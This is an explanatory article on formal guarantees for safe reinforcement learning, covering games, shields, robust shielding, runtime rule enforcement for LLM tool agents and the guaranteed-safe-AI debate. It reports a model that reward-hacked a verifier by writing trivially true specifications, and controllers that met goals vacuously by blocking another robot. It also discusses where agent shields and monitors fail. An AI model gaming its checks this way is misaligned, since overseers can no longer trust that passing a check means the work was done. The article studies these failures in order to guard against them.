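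Bouyer and colleagues proved that an optimal memoryless strategy always exists for co-Büchi conditions, which require that certain states be visited only finitely often. A robot that must eventually stop entering the kitchen gains nothing by delaying its last visit, because rewards collected before that visit don't affect its average over an infinite run. They also proved that the opponent needs no memory in any mean-payoff parity game.

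Adding rewards doesn't move the problem into a harder known complexity class. Deciding whether the agent can guarantee an average of at least 9, for example, is in NP ∩ coNP, as is solving a parity game without rewards. This means that the correct answer, whether yes or no, has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. But the running time of Bouyer and colleagues' algorithm for finding the answer grows exponentially with the number of priorities, though only polynomially with the size of the game and of the rewards.

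### Rewarding promptness

Whether an agent gains by delaying depends on the reward as much as on the specification. Bloem and colleagues give the example of an arbiter, a circuit that grants clients access to a shared resource. The specification is that every request eventually gets a grant. If the designer also wants few grants and gives a reward of 1 for each clock tick without a grant, an arbiter that issues a grant every $k$ ticks scores $1 - 1/k$, so a slower arbiter always scores higher. The designer could instead reward quick grants, which removes any gain from waiting. In one of their examples, a run in which every request gets its grant immediately scores 1, and a run in which each grant comes one tick late scores 1/2.

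Bloem and colleagues prefer such a reward to a hard deadline, because the right deadline depends on the number of clients and the length of a tick. A designer who wants both few grants and quick ones can rank the two rewards, using the second only to choose between strategies that do equally well on the first.

Another option is to require that the delay be bounded without specifying the bound. *Easy to Win, Hard to Master* (Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) studies games with such a condition, called parity games with costs. An odd priority counts as a request, and a higher even priority answers it. Moves can have a cost, and a run satisfies the condition if there is some number $b$ such that all but finitely many requests are answered at a cost of at most $b$. If every move costs 1, the cost is the waiting time. The robot with ever longer gaps would lose such a game, while a robot with gaps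 of a million steps would win.

A player who can win one of these games can do so without memory. If the game has $n$ states and every move adds 1 to the delay, a memoryless strategy can keep the delay to at most $n$ steps, and deciding who wins takes only polynomial time. Achieving the smallest possible $b$ can be much harder. Weinert and Zimmermann proved that deciding whether a player can keep to a given $b$ is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it may take an enormous amount of time.

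Optimal play can also require exponentially more memory than winning. A high even priority answers every lower request, so a player without memory can win by always heading for the highest answer, even when a lower one would be enough and quicker to reach. Optimal play may require tracking which requests are open and the order in which they came. Weinert and Zimmermann constructed games with $d$ kinds of request in which an optimal strategy needs $2^{d-1}$ memory states, or 1,024 for eleven kinds. These games also have $d$ strategies of increasing size, each with a smaller delay than the one before, so a designer can trade memory for speed gradually. But in Streett games, where each kind of request can have its own unrelated answer, winning with costs is already as hard as optimal play.

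### A limit on the time between visits

A limit on the time between visits turns a recurring goal into a safety specification. Wen and colleagues enforced such a limit in an experiment with two corner cells on a 3-by-3 grid by adding a counter of moves since the last visit to the state. With the counter, the game has a maximally permissive strategy, so the two-stage method loses only the reward that the deadline itself rules out.

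They tried six limits and also ran the method on the original specification, for which their program could only compute an ordinary permissive strategy without memory:

| Limit on moves between visits | Highest learned reward | Learning time | Learning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain permissive strategy) | 5.74 | 10 s | 200,000 |
| 4 | 8.09 | 10 s | 190,000 |
| 6 | 8.87 | 16 s | 330,000 |
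| 8 | 9.24 | 27 s | 550,000 |
| 10 | 9.46 | 42 s | 830,000 |
| 14 | 9.70 | 84 s | 1.72 million |
| 20 | 9.86 | 276 s | 5.34 million |

Oddly, the robot with no stated limit earned the least. The plain permissive strategy has no memory, so it has to keep the robot on course all the time instead of letting it wander for a while and then sending it back to the corner. The counter provides that memory, and at a limit of 4 it raised the reward by 41% without increasing learning time.

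The rewards in the table follow a pattern that Wen and colleagues don't mention. For a limit of $L$ they equal

$$10 - \frac{0.9^{L}}{1 - 0.9^{L}}$$

to all four decimals that the paper gives. This is the score of a robot that earns 1 on every move except one in every $L$. So a trip to a corner seems to cost the robot exactly one reward, as a visit to $s_1$ does in the returning game. The plain permissive strategy fits the formula too, with $L = 2$: its robot misses every second reward.

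Raising the limit from 4 to 20 cut the shortfall from 1.91 to 0.14 but multiplied the learning time by 28. The product of grid and counter grows with the limit, and the learner has to gather experience separately for each value of the counter.

The robot must also be able to meet the deadline. In a finite game without chance, a player who can force a visit can do so within as many moves as there are states, so some deadline always works. But if the robot has to cross a slippery tile where every attempt may fail, no fixed number of attempts is guaranteed to be enough, so the robot could miss any deadline.

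### Strategy templates

Strategy templates let a designer describe winning behaviour without setting a deadline. Anand and colleagues build their shield on them. A template sorts some of the agent's actions into three kinds:

- **Unsafe actions**, which the agent must never take.
- **Co-live actions**, which it may take for a while but must eventually give up.
- **Live groups**, which are sets of actions that must recur. If the agent is infinitely often in a state where a group offers an action, it must take actions from that group infinitely often.

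The returning game needs only one live group, which contains the single move from $s_0$ to $s_1$. The winning strategies are exactly those that follow this template, including the ones with ever longer gaps. This is consistent with the impossibility of a maximally permissive strategy, because a permissive strategy specifies which actions are allowed at each step, whereas a template is a condition on whole infinite runs. A separate mechanism must still ensure that the agent meets that condition.

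If the goal is several moves away, the template for a Büchi condition has a live group for each stage on the way to it. One group contains the moves that reach the goal, the next contains the moves that bring the agent within one stage of it, and so on. A program can compute a template from the graph of possible moves without knowing probabilities or rewards, and in the worst case this takes about as long as computing a single winning strategy. The program treats chance as an opponent when satisfaction must be sure, and as random when satisfaction need only be almost sure.

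### A shield with an adjustable strength

The shield of Anand and colleagues, called STARs (Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields), works on an agent that has already finished training. Many learned strategies assign a probability to every action, and the shield adjusts these probabilities as the agent runs. Suppose the agent would take action $a$ with probability $\mu(a)$. The shield replaces this with

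$$\mu''(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe,} \\ \mu(a) - \eta\, c & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live,} \\ \mu(a) + \eta\, c & \text{if } a \text{ is in a live group,} \\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For a co-live action, the counter $c$ is the number of times the agent has taken it. For a live group, it is the number of chances the agent has had to take an action from the group since it last took one. The enforcement parameter $\eta$ sets how strongly the shield reacts. The shield then turns negative values into zeros, rescales the values to sum to 1, removes any action whose probability is at or below a small threshold $\theta$, and rescales again.

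Suppose a trained robot in the returning game stays in $s_0$ with probability 0.9 and leaves with probability 0.1, and $\eta$ is 0.05. After ten visits to $s_0$ without leaving, the counter adds 0.5 to the number for leaving, which becomes 0.6. The two numbers now sum to 1.5, so the chance of leaving is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. It would be 0.55 after twenty visits and 0.85 after a hundred. When the robot leaves, the counter resets to zero and the chance returns to 0.1. The shield reduces the robot's chance of staying ten times in a row from 35% to about 5%.

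The threshold turns an almost-sure guarantee into a sure one. Without it, staying would always have some positive probability, so the robot could in principle stay for ever. With $\theta = 0.05$, the chance of staying falls to the threshold after 340 visits, and the shield then removes the option. The shield removes co-live actions in a similar way. If a robot would enter the kitchen half the time and $\eta$ is 0.05, it can enter only ten times.

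If the agent assigns probability 1 to an unsafe action, the safe actions all have probability 0 and the shield cannot rescale them, so the designer first has to give every action a small probability.

The designer can change $\eta$ while the robot is working, for instance by raising it when the battery runs low. The template can also change. If someone adds a goal, a program computes a template for it and merges this with the existing one, resolving any conflicts. If a motor fails permanently, the program marks the actions that need it as unsafe. In both cases the guarantee continues to hold only if the robot can still win from its current state under the new conditions.

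### How little reward the shield can cost

Anand and colleagues proved that for every margin $\varepsilon > 0$, the designer can choose $\eta$ and $\theta$ so that the shielded agent earns at least the unshielded agent's reward minus $\varepsilon$. For discounted reward, the theorem requires that the agent can win from every state. The proof uses the fact that almost all of a discounted reward comes from an initial stretch of the run, where a weak enough shield barely changes what happens.

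For average reward, a second condition is that the agent can get from any state to any other. Suppose a robot stands in a hall that gives a reward of 12 per step but has no charger. One-way doors lead to an east room that gives 2 per step and a west room that gives 10, both with a charger. A robot that must keep recharging has to leave the hall eventually, and its best choice is west. But the template has no information about rewards, so it puts both doors in the same live group, and the shield raises the chance of each by the same amount. If the trained robot practically never leaves the hall by itself, it will end up in the east room in about half of runs, and its average reward across runs will be about 6 instead of 10. Reducing $\eta$ delays this outcome but does not prevent it.

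The average-reward theorem covers Büchi conditions, and it extends to other parity conditions if the agent can always get from a state with an odd priority to one with a higher even priority.

The returning game meets all the conditions, so one can calculate the loss. Without the shield, the robot that leaves with probability 0.1 spends ten steps at a time in $s_0$ and averages 9.09. With $\eta = 0.05$ it spends about 4.9 steps there and averages 8.32. With $\eta = 0.0001$ the shield lowers its average by less than 0.01. But the right $\eta$ depends on the robot. One that leaves with probability 0.001 averages 9.99 without a shield. With $\eta = 0.0001$ and a negligible threshold, its stays shrink from 1,000 steps to about 120 and its average falls by roughly 0.07. The counter has more time to grow when the agent rarely takes the required action. In the proof, the permissible $\eta$ shrinks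 with the square of that action's probability. A designer who treats the trained agent as a black box doesn't know this probability and has to find $\eta$ by trial.

Anand and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent can get from any state to any other and gives every action some positive probability, it satisfies a Büchi condition almost surely even without a shield, because it keeps reaching the goal by chance. In these environments, the shield makes visits to the goal more frequent and, if the designer asks for sure satisfaction, rules out any run that avoids them.

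Their main experiment therefore compared the shield with a simpler way of making visits more frequent, adding random noise to the agent's choices. They generated 383 grids with random walls, between 5 and 13 cells wide, and trained a robot on each to maximise average reward. They then ran each robot for 100,000 steps with a goal region it had to keep visiting. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the goal much more often than the noisy one. Noise never raised the frequency beyond a low level, because a noisy robot explores the whole grid, while the shield favours moves towards the goal. Enforcing the goal more strongly increased visits but reduced reward, and reward fell faster on grids where the goal was far from the cells that gave reward.

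Random noise is a weak baseline, but Anand and colleagues couldn't compare their shield with the most similar earlier ones because those programs weren't available. They also tested the shield on a simulated lunar lander. The trained lander touched down safely but not always on the landing pad, so they used the shield to direct it there. They provide recordings of this but no success rates.

### Learning the rewards and the odds on the way

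A shield of this kind needs a trained agent. An agent that starts without knowing the rewards or the probabilities must learn them while satisfying the specification.

If everything is known, the designer can solve the problem in three steps, which Anand and colleagues take from Almagor, Kupferman and Velner (2016). The designer finds the regions where the agent can keep satisfying the specification forever, computes the best average reward in each, and sends the agent to the best region it can reach.

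Within a single region where every move can be undone, a finite period of exploration does not lower the long-run average reward. A robot can therefore try everything for a fixed time, choose the strategy that looks best, and then alternate long stretches of that strategy with visits to the charger. It can plan those visits from the graph of possible moves alone, so a bad estimate may lower its reward but cannot make it miss its visits.

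Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018), in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, proved such guarantees for parity conditions. They assume that the agent knows which transitions are possible and has a positive lower bound on their probabilities. Without such a bound, the agent couldn't tell when it had explored enough, as in the hall with two levers. For any margin $\varepsilon$ and failure rate $\delta$, a finite-memory strategy can then satisfy the specification almost surely and come within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward with probability at least $1 - \delta$. With infinite memory, the agent can satisfy the specification surely, where that is possible, with the same reward guarantee. They also showed that stronger combinations are impossible in some environments. The reward guarantee remains approximate and probabilistic because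 any finite sample can be unrepresentative.

An example shows why sure satisfaction can take infinite memory here. Suppose a robot must either reach a platform infinitely often or, from some point on, stay in its dock for ever. Only the platform pays, and each attempt to reach it fails with probability 1/2. A robot that never stops trying satisfies the specification almost surely, but not on the run where every attempt fails. So let it allow itself eleven attempts before its first visit to the platform, twelve before the second, thirteen before the third and so on, and let it return to the dock for good if they all fail. Now every run satisfies the specification, and the probability that the robot ever gives up is at most

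$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 2^{-(k+10)} = 2^{-10},$$

or about 0.1%. With a fixed limit of eleven attempts, it would give up with probability 1/2,048 each time, which means that it would almost surely end up in the dock, earning nothing.

The 2025 method of Kazemi and colleagues also combines an omega-regular specification with an average reward, and it learns without first estimating the transition probabilities. They prove that it converges in environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, but they do not show how many steps it needs before the user can rely on the result.

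None of these methods can make up for a one-way door that stops the robot from returning to the hall. If the robot has to enter a room to learn its reward, and it tries the east room first, it will learn to average 2 there and never discover the 10 in the west room.

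## What the guarantee assumes about the world and the specification

A winning strategy's guarantee holds in the model used to compute it, and carries over to a real robot only if that model includes everything that can go wrong. Suppose a robot works on both banks of a river, with 500 cells on each bank and a one-cell bridge between them. It must never fall into the river, and it must keep visiting both banks. In the model, crossing the bridge always succeeds, so all 1,001 states belong to the winning region. In reality, the robot slips off the bridge once in 10,000 crossings. If the designer adds this outcome to the model, the winning region becomes empty, because a robot that keeps visiting both banks must keep crossing and will almost surely fall in eventually.

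If the specification is only that the robot never falls in, the robot can still satisfy it from any of the 1,000 cells on the banks by staying off the bridge. But a shield computed from the incomplete model doesn't block the bridge, so a robot that crosses 100 times a day has about a 97% chance of falling in within a year.

For a safety specification, other errors in the model are less serious. Wrong probabilities do not weaken a classical shield. If the model includes an outcome that never happens in reality, the agent may earn less reward, as with the water tank, but it is no less safe.

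### Learning the model from data

Engineers who don't know every outcome can collect observations, but no number of observations proves that something can't happen, as in the hall with two levers. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard statistical method that turns a count into a range containing the true probability with a chosen confidence. If the robot crosses the bridge 10,000 times without falling, the 95% interval for the chance of a fall still extends to 0.00037. A shield that tolerates no risk would therefore have to keep blocking the bridge, no matter how many safe crossings were recorded.

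A common workaround is to assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is one in a thousand, 3,688 crossings without a fall are enough to rule out falling with the same confidence. In this example the assumption is false. The robot has a 69% chance of completing 3,688 crossings without a fall, in which case the program would wrongly classify the bridge as safe.

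Robust shielding extends probabilistic shielding by keeping the whole range of possible values for each probability in the model. It allows only strategies whose probability of failure stays within the limit for every combination of values in those ranges. Suppose the limit is 5% and a robot has crashed on 2 of 100 trips by a fast route. The best estimate of the risk is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%, so a robust shield blocks the route. After 200 crashes in 10,000 trips, the estimate is still 2%, but the interval is now 1.7% to 2.3%, so the shield allows the route. If the reward per trip is 10 for the fast route and 8 for the safe one, the robot receives 2 less per trip until there is enough data for the shield to allow the fast route.

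A shield built from the best estimate alone would avoid this loss but be unreliable. If the true risk is 7%, 100 trips have a 29% chance of producing five crashes or fewer, and the shield would then allow a route that breaks the limit.

The guarantee of a robust shield therefore combines a limit on the probability of failure with a confidence level. With a limit of 5% and a confidence of 95%, there is at least a 95% chance that the ranges contain all the true probabilities, and in that case every strategy the shield allows fails at most 5% of the time. The theorem gives no bound on failure if any true probability lies outside its range. Because the confidence has to cover all the ranges at once, each range must be wider than it would be on its own. A grid with 225 states and five actions has up to 253,125 possible transitions, so each range can have only about a 0.0000002 probability of being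 wrong. The range for an outcome that never occurred in 10,000 attempts would then still extend up to 0.0016, more than four times as far as if the confidence had to cover only that range.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best reward under the shield approaches the best safe reward as data accumulate, but their bound on the reward lost for a given amount of data can be extremely loose. For undiscounted reward, the bound includes a limit on how long a run can take to settle, and their general value for this limit is 10¹¹ steps for a model with ten states and a smallest probability of 0.1.

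The experiments give a better idea of the loss in practice. They cover six simulated tasks, two versions each of managing a media-streaming buffer, crossing a grid with bombs and playing Pac-Man. The program drew between 10 and 20,000 samples from a simulator for every action in every state, or up to 22.5 million in total for the grid. With few samples, the robust shields earned noticeably less reward than a shield built from the true probabilities, and in one version of Pac-Man the program couldn't build a robust shield because no strategy met the limit in the worst case. With more samples, the robust shields earned close to the same reward as the shield built from the true probabilities. Shields built from best estimates of the probabilities often earned high rewards early on, but frequently missed the required level of safety until samples were plentiful.

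The robust shields stayed within their limits in all these tests, but the tests were small, with 15 episodes per measurement and three training runs. In the task with the strictest limit, 1%, a strategy that failed twice as often as allowed would have a 40% chance of completing all 45 episodes without failing. For limits this strict, the proof is better evidence of safety than the experiment.

### Exploring without knowing the dangers

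The program had to try actions in the simulator to learn how risky they were, including moves that led straight onto a bomb. In the real world, somebody would have to take those risks before the shield existed. Records of a careful operator's past trips are safer to collect, but they contain no information about the actions the operator avoided, so a robust shield would have to assume the worst about those actions.

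An agent that starts with no knowledge cannot be sure of exploring safely. Suppose a robot has to press one of two unmarked buttons, and one of them destroys it. If it presses the left button with probability $q$, it is destroyed with probability $q$ when the left button is the dangerous one and $1-q$ when the right one is. Whatever rule the robot follows, at least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more. Letting the robot wait helps only if someone knows that waiting is safe.

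Every method of safe exploration relies on something the designer knows beforehand. A classical shield needs the list of possible outcomes. Some other methods need a strategy that is already known to be safe, and the agent moves away from it in small steps. Others use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must keep falling as the system moves. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that a suitable Lyapunov function is hard to construct in practice. Still others rely on a statistical assumption about the unknown dynamics.

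Prior knowledge also helps with the problem Yang and colleagues found, which is that no fixed number of samples is enough to learn most formulas. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, notes that this result holds even if the number of samples may grow faster than any polynomial. It lists several assumptions that make guarantees possible again, including a lower bound on the non-zero probabilities, a map of the possible transitions, and a bound on how long the starting state affects the environment. These guarantees apply to the agent's final strategy and don't prevent it from pressing the wrong button while it learns.

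### Knowing the state, and having few enough of them

A shield also needs accurate information about the system's state. Wen and colleagues assume that the positions of both robots are always observable. In the braking game, an error of one cell can cause a crash. Suppose a car has four free cells ahead but its sensor reports five. The shield then allows speed 2, which needs five free cells. If the car slides, it ends up one cell from the wall at speed 2, and the shield can no longer guarantee that it will stop in time.

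A designer who knows that the sensor is never wrong by more than one cell can have the shield assume the shortest distance consistent with the readings. This restores the guarantee but lowers the reward. When the sensor shows nine free cells, there might be only eight, so the shield would no longer allow speed 3, which needs nine.

Such bounds are much harder to get when a neural network has to interpret camera images. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into guards for simulated laboratory robots. The guards intervened at most 0.5% of the time and didn't reduce task success. For most tasks, however, the violation count came from the safety layer's own log, and only a pouring experiment had an independent check. If a guard misinterprets the scene, it may neither block a violation nor record it.

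The number of states limits these methods too. Wen and colleagues' largest grid had 19,440 states after deletion, and the safety models in the robust-shielding experiments had between 225 and 4,950. The full tasks can be much larger. The Pac-Man task has up to about 1.2 trillion states because each of 28 cells may or may not hold a coin, but the shield can again ignore the coins and needs only 4,624 states.

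The safety guarantee still holds when the shield ignores details that don't affect safety, but ignoring them can reduce reward. The theorem about near-optimal reward requires that the simplified history determine the full one. This is true of Pac-Man, where the path taken determines which coins are left. In one of the streaming tasks, the shield ignores a buffer that fills and empties at random, so the safety theorem applies but the reward theorem doesn't.

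Designers can also train a neural network to learn a simplified model from data, which can handle richer observations. According to Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, shields built on learned dynamics generally lack guarantees for a finite number of samples.

### Winning without doing what was meant

Even with a perfect model and perfect sensors, a winning strategy may not do what the designer wanted. The problem is common when the specification includes an assumption about the environment. In one of their experiments, Wen and colleagues required the controlled robot to keep visiting two corners of the grid, provided that the other robot kept visiting the other two:

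$$(\mathsf{G\,F}\, a_1 \wedge \mathsf{G\,F}\, a_2) \;\rightarrow\; (\mathsf{G\,F}\, g_1 \wedge \mathsf{G\,F}\, g_2).$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the other robot's corners, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the controlled robot's. Without the assumption, the other robot might obstruct the controlled one forever. But an implication is also true when its first half is false, so the controlled robot satisfies this formula if it stops the other robot from reaching one of its own corners.

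On that grid it can't do so by parking in a corner, because the other robot may drive into it and the controlled robot must avoid collisions. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) studied a maze where a robot can only enter an empty cell. (GR(1) specifications have this form, in which a list of recurring assumptions implies a list of recurring goals.) The maze has three columns and two rows, and walls in the outer columns mean that both robots can only change rows in the middle column. The controlled robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right cells, and the other robot has to keep visiting the lower left and upper right. *Slugs*, the program that Wen and colleagues had used, produced a strategy for this problem in which the controlled robot waits until the other has left the lower left cell and reached the upper row, then drives into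 the lower left cell and stays there forever. The other robot can never return to that cell, so the controlled robot satisfies the specification without visiting its own upper corner.

Rewards make this worse. A permissive strategy includes every memoryless winning strategy, including those that block. If standing still earns more than driving, an agent that learns among the winning strategies has a reason to choose one that blocks, because patrolling without blocking gives up some reward on every trip.

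Majumdar and colleagues require in addition that, after any finite history, the other robot could still reach its corners infinitely often if it chose to. A designer can't add this condition as another formula about the run. Suppose the other robot never leaves its starting cell. The run may look the same whether the controlled robot has left the way open or not, and only the first case is acceptable. The synthesis program therefore has to take into account what else could have happened. They built this into an algorithm and compared it with the usual one:

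| Maze (columns by rows) | Usual method, all blocking | Environment-friendly method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 by 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 by 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 by 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

The states in the table are those of the resulting strategy. Blocking is simpler, which may be why the usual method found it every time. When Majumdar and colleagues made blocking impossible by letting the other robot jump over the controlled one, the strategies were much closer in size, with 35 states against 50 on the smallest maze.

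As they acknowledge, the new condition still requires only that the other robot has some way of reaching its corners, which may not be a way it can use. If that robot had to recharge in the lower left before going to the upper right, even the environment-friendly strategy could stop it. Obliging games also enforce some cooperation, but they are harder to win because the controlled robot has to meet its goals whether or not the other robot meets the assumptions. *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (Hausmann and Piterman, 2024) shows how to solve them more efficiently.

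A specification can also fail when the environment breaks an assumption on its own. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, give the example of a robot that must keep vacuuming every room if every door keeps opening. If one door stays shut for good, the specification is satisfied whatever the robot does, so the robot may stop cleaning. They compute in advance a strategy for every possible set of working doors, which makes 1,024 strategies for ten doors. As the robot runs, monitors estimate how likely each door is to keep opening, and the robot uses these estimates to choose a strategy. In the long run, it almost surely settles on the strategy that cleans as many rooms as the working doors allow. The proof assumes that the doors don't respond adversarially to the robot and that each working door opens within bounded intervals. In tests, the method settled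 within a few hundred steps.

Such cases are examples of vacuous satisfaction. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) illustrates this with a formula about requests that is trivially true in any system where no request ever happens. Non-vacuous synthesis tries to exclude such solutions by adding examples of intended behaviour, which a program generates from the formula. *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023) lets the user supply examples as well. This can exclude more unintended solutions, because examples generated from the formula cannot reflect an intention that its author forgot to write down.

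### Is a specification harder to exploit than a reward?

Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that specifications describe tasks better than rewards do. A reward has to define the agent's goal and also guide its learning, and these two purposes can conflict. To teach a warehouse robot to move boxes, a designer has to decide how much a delivery is worth relative to a collision, when to reward it, and how much to reward partial progress. With a specification, the designer writes "eventually reach the target, and always avoid obstacles". Such requirements are also easy to combine and have a precise meaning that others can check.

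Hahn and colleagues also recommend specifications, but they are more cautious. They write that designers cannot eliminate specification gaming beforehand, and that detecting it can reveal constraints they left out. The blocking robots support this view, since no reward was involved and the error was in a formula that most readers would have accepted.

How easily a robot can satisfy a specification in an unintended way seems to depend on the kind of requirement. "Never enter this area" is hard to satisfy in an unintended way if the sensors are reliable, and unlike a penalty, it can't be outweighed by enough reward elsewhere. Requirements to achieve something, and requirements that apply only under some condition, are easier to satisfy in a useless way. One practical advantage of specifications is that a program can search for loopholes before anyone deploys the robot. Majumdar and colleagues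 found the blocking strategy by reading what *slugs* had produced, though somebody still has to recognise that the result is wrong.

### Rules for agents that use tools

These methods may suit language-model agents even though nobody has a complete model of how a customer, a website or the language model itself will behave. Such agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands such as "look up this order" or "refund this payment". A program can check each call before it runs, using only the history of earlier calls and their results.

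*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called Agent-C. One of its rules lets the agent look up an order only after identifying the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C translates the rules into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether the next call would break a rule. If it would, the model has to generate another call. Agent-C can intervene while an openly available model is still generating the call, but with a closed model it can only check the complete call and request a new one if that call breaks a rule.

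They tested it on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. "Conformance" is the share of cases in which the agent kept to the rules, and "utility" is the share of tasks it completed while also keeping to them:

| Model | Conformance without and with Agent-C | Utility without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4%, 100% | 71.8%, 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7%, 100% | 66.1%, 70.6% |

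The 100% figure follows from the design, since the system only executes calls that pass the check. The gain in utility is more informative, but it doesn't show that enforcing the rules has no downside. Without Agent-C, a task the agent completed by breaking a rule counts as a failure, so some of the gain may come from tasks the agent could already complete by breaking rules. The gain was larger for a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, whose utility in the shop rose from 25.5% to 53.3%.

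Rules of this form are safety specifications, which an agent can satisfy by doing nothing. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adds goals. It starts from a manual written for people, such as a company's rules for business trips. Under these rules, the agent must check the distance before booking anything, may not book a flight for a journey under 500 km, may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available, and must eventually book the trip. A program turns the rules about order into a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. The program then computes a strategy template, of the kind described for recurring goals, that marks which calls are unsafe and which make progress.

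The agent has to end each task by calling "done", and the shield blocks this call until every obligation is met. This makes "eventually book the trip" much easier to enforce than "keep returning to the charger", because the task is supposed to end and the shield can prevent it from ending before the trip is booked. When the shield blocks a call, it suggests a permitted one, but an agent that receives these suggestions only as text can ignore them all and never book the trip. For such an agent, the guarantee covers what it may do but not whether it finishes.

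In tests on three benchmarks, small open models with the shield followed the manual better than proprietary models without it. But the shield depends on language models at two points. Several translate the manual into formulas and check the result against test cases, though the paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove every requirement has been captured correctly. Another reads the task and the tools' replies while the agent works and labels them for the shield. If it mislabels a reply, the shield correctly applies the rules to a false record of events, which is the same perception problem that robots have.

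Other results from 2026 show how differently enforcement can affect success:

- *Soteria* (2026) reports no violations in five runs on an airline benchmark. The agent completed 60.0% of tasks in the main experiment, where it could retry its plan up to eight times. With three retries, the average over the five runs was 50.8%.
- In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, an agent had to obtain confirmation before changing a production system. With a shield, a model with 3 billion parameters succeeded in 38.7% of episodes instead of 3.3%, because it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. In one setting, a smaller model always began with a forbidden command, never succeeded and always halted safely. The safety model behind the shield had only 96 combinations of state and action.
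- In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), enforcement cost a median of two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning. In 79 episodes no permitted route to the goal existed, so a correct shield had to let the mission fail.

A shield can therefore raise the success rate when the rules describe a sensible way of working and the agent can recover from a blocked action, but it lowers the rate when the rules forbid the only way to finish the task.

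The guarantee applies only to the tool calls that the rules cover. A booking can follow every rule and still be for the wrong day, and the agent can give a customer wrong information without calling any tool. Rules are also harder to write for more general tools. A command that refunds an order has a few possible effects, whereas one that runs arbitrary code can do anything a program can do.

### Proofs as rewards

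Developers can also reward a language model for writing code that a program can prove correct, instead of blocking the model's actions. In languages such as Dafny and Verus, a programmer writes a specification next to the code, stating, for instance, what must be true of the inputs and the result. A verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the specification for every permitted input. This is a much stronger check than testing, because a model can pass tests with code that works only for the tested inputs.

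The proof still depends on the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that in Verus, the user provides the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output is in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list is provably correct. The specification also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input.

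Reward hacking is possible when the model also writes the specification. *Re:Form* (2025) trained a model to write Dafny specifications for existing code and rewarded it when the verifier found that the code met them. The model learned to write weak specifications that were trivially true. For a function that returns the larger of two numbers, such a specification might require only that the result is a number, and the verifier would correctly accept it. *Re:Form* therefore added a reward based on comparing the logical strength of specifications, where a stronger specification rules out more behaviour. This discourages trivial specifications, but a strong specification can still describe something the user didn't want.

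*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on program verifiers "newer and thinner" than the related work on language models and verification. It also describes generating verified code as harder than generating proofs for existing code.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to extend guarantees of this kind to powerful AI systems in general. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may bound the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

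The main argument for the programme is that testing is a weak basis for trust when a single failure could be catastrophic, because it covers only the situations somebody thought of, while a proof covers every situation in the model. Nobody has to understand the inner workings of a large neural network either, because a small component can check what the network proposes, as a shield does, and the proof need only cover that component. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one, so people could use AI systems they don't trust to produce the proofs.

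Critics mainly doubt that anyone can build the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that for the physical world they can at best cover rough approximations. He thinks most of the serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model in the detail a proof would need. A second objection is that nobody has a formula for a specification like "do no serious harm to people", even though simpler ones like "never enter this cell" are easy to formalise. A system that searches hard for high reward is likely to find whatever an attempted formula leaves out.

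Supporters can answer that the guarantee was always meant to be relative to a model, and that a model can include its own uncertainty. Robust shields do this by using ranges for unknown probabilities, and they become cautious where data are scarce. But they do so for models with a few thousand states, and the ranges cover only states that somebody has already listed, so the shields don't protect against a kind of event that is missing from the list.

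The objections are weakest inside a computer. The rules of a programming language are themselves a formal model, so a proof about a program is close to a proof about what the program will do, provided the hardware and compiler work. A shield on tool calls has a similar advantage, because it controls which commands reach the tools. But it is much harder to express in a formula what those commands will do to people, which is what a programme that aims to prevent catastrophes most needs.
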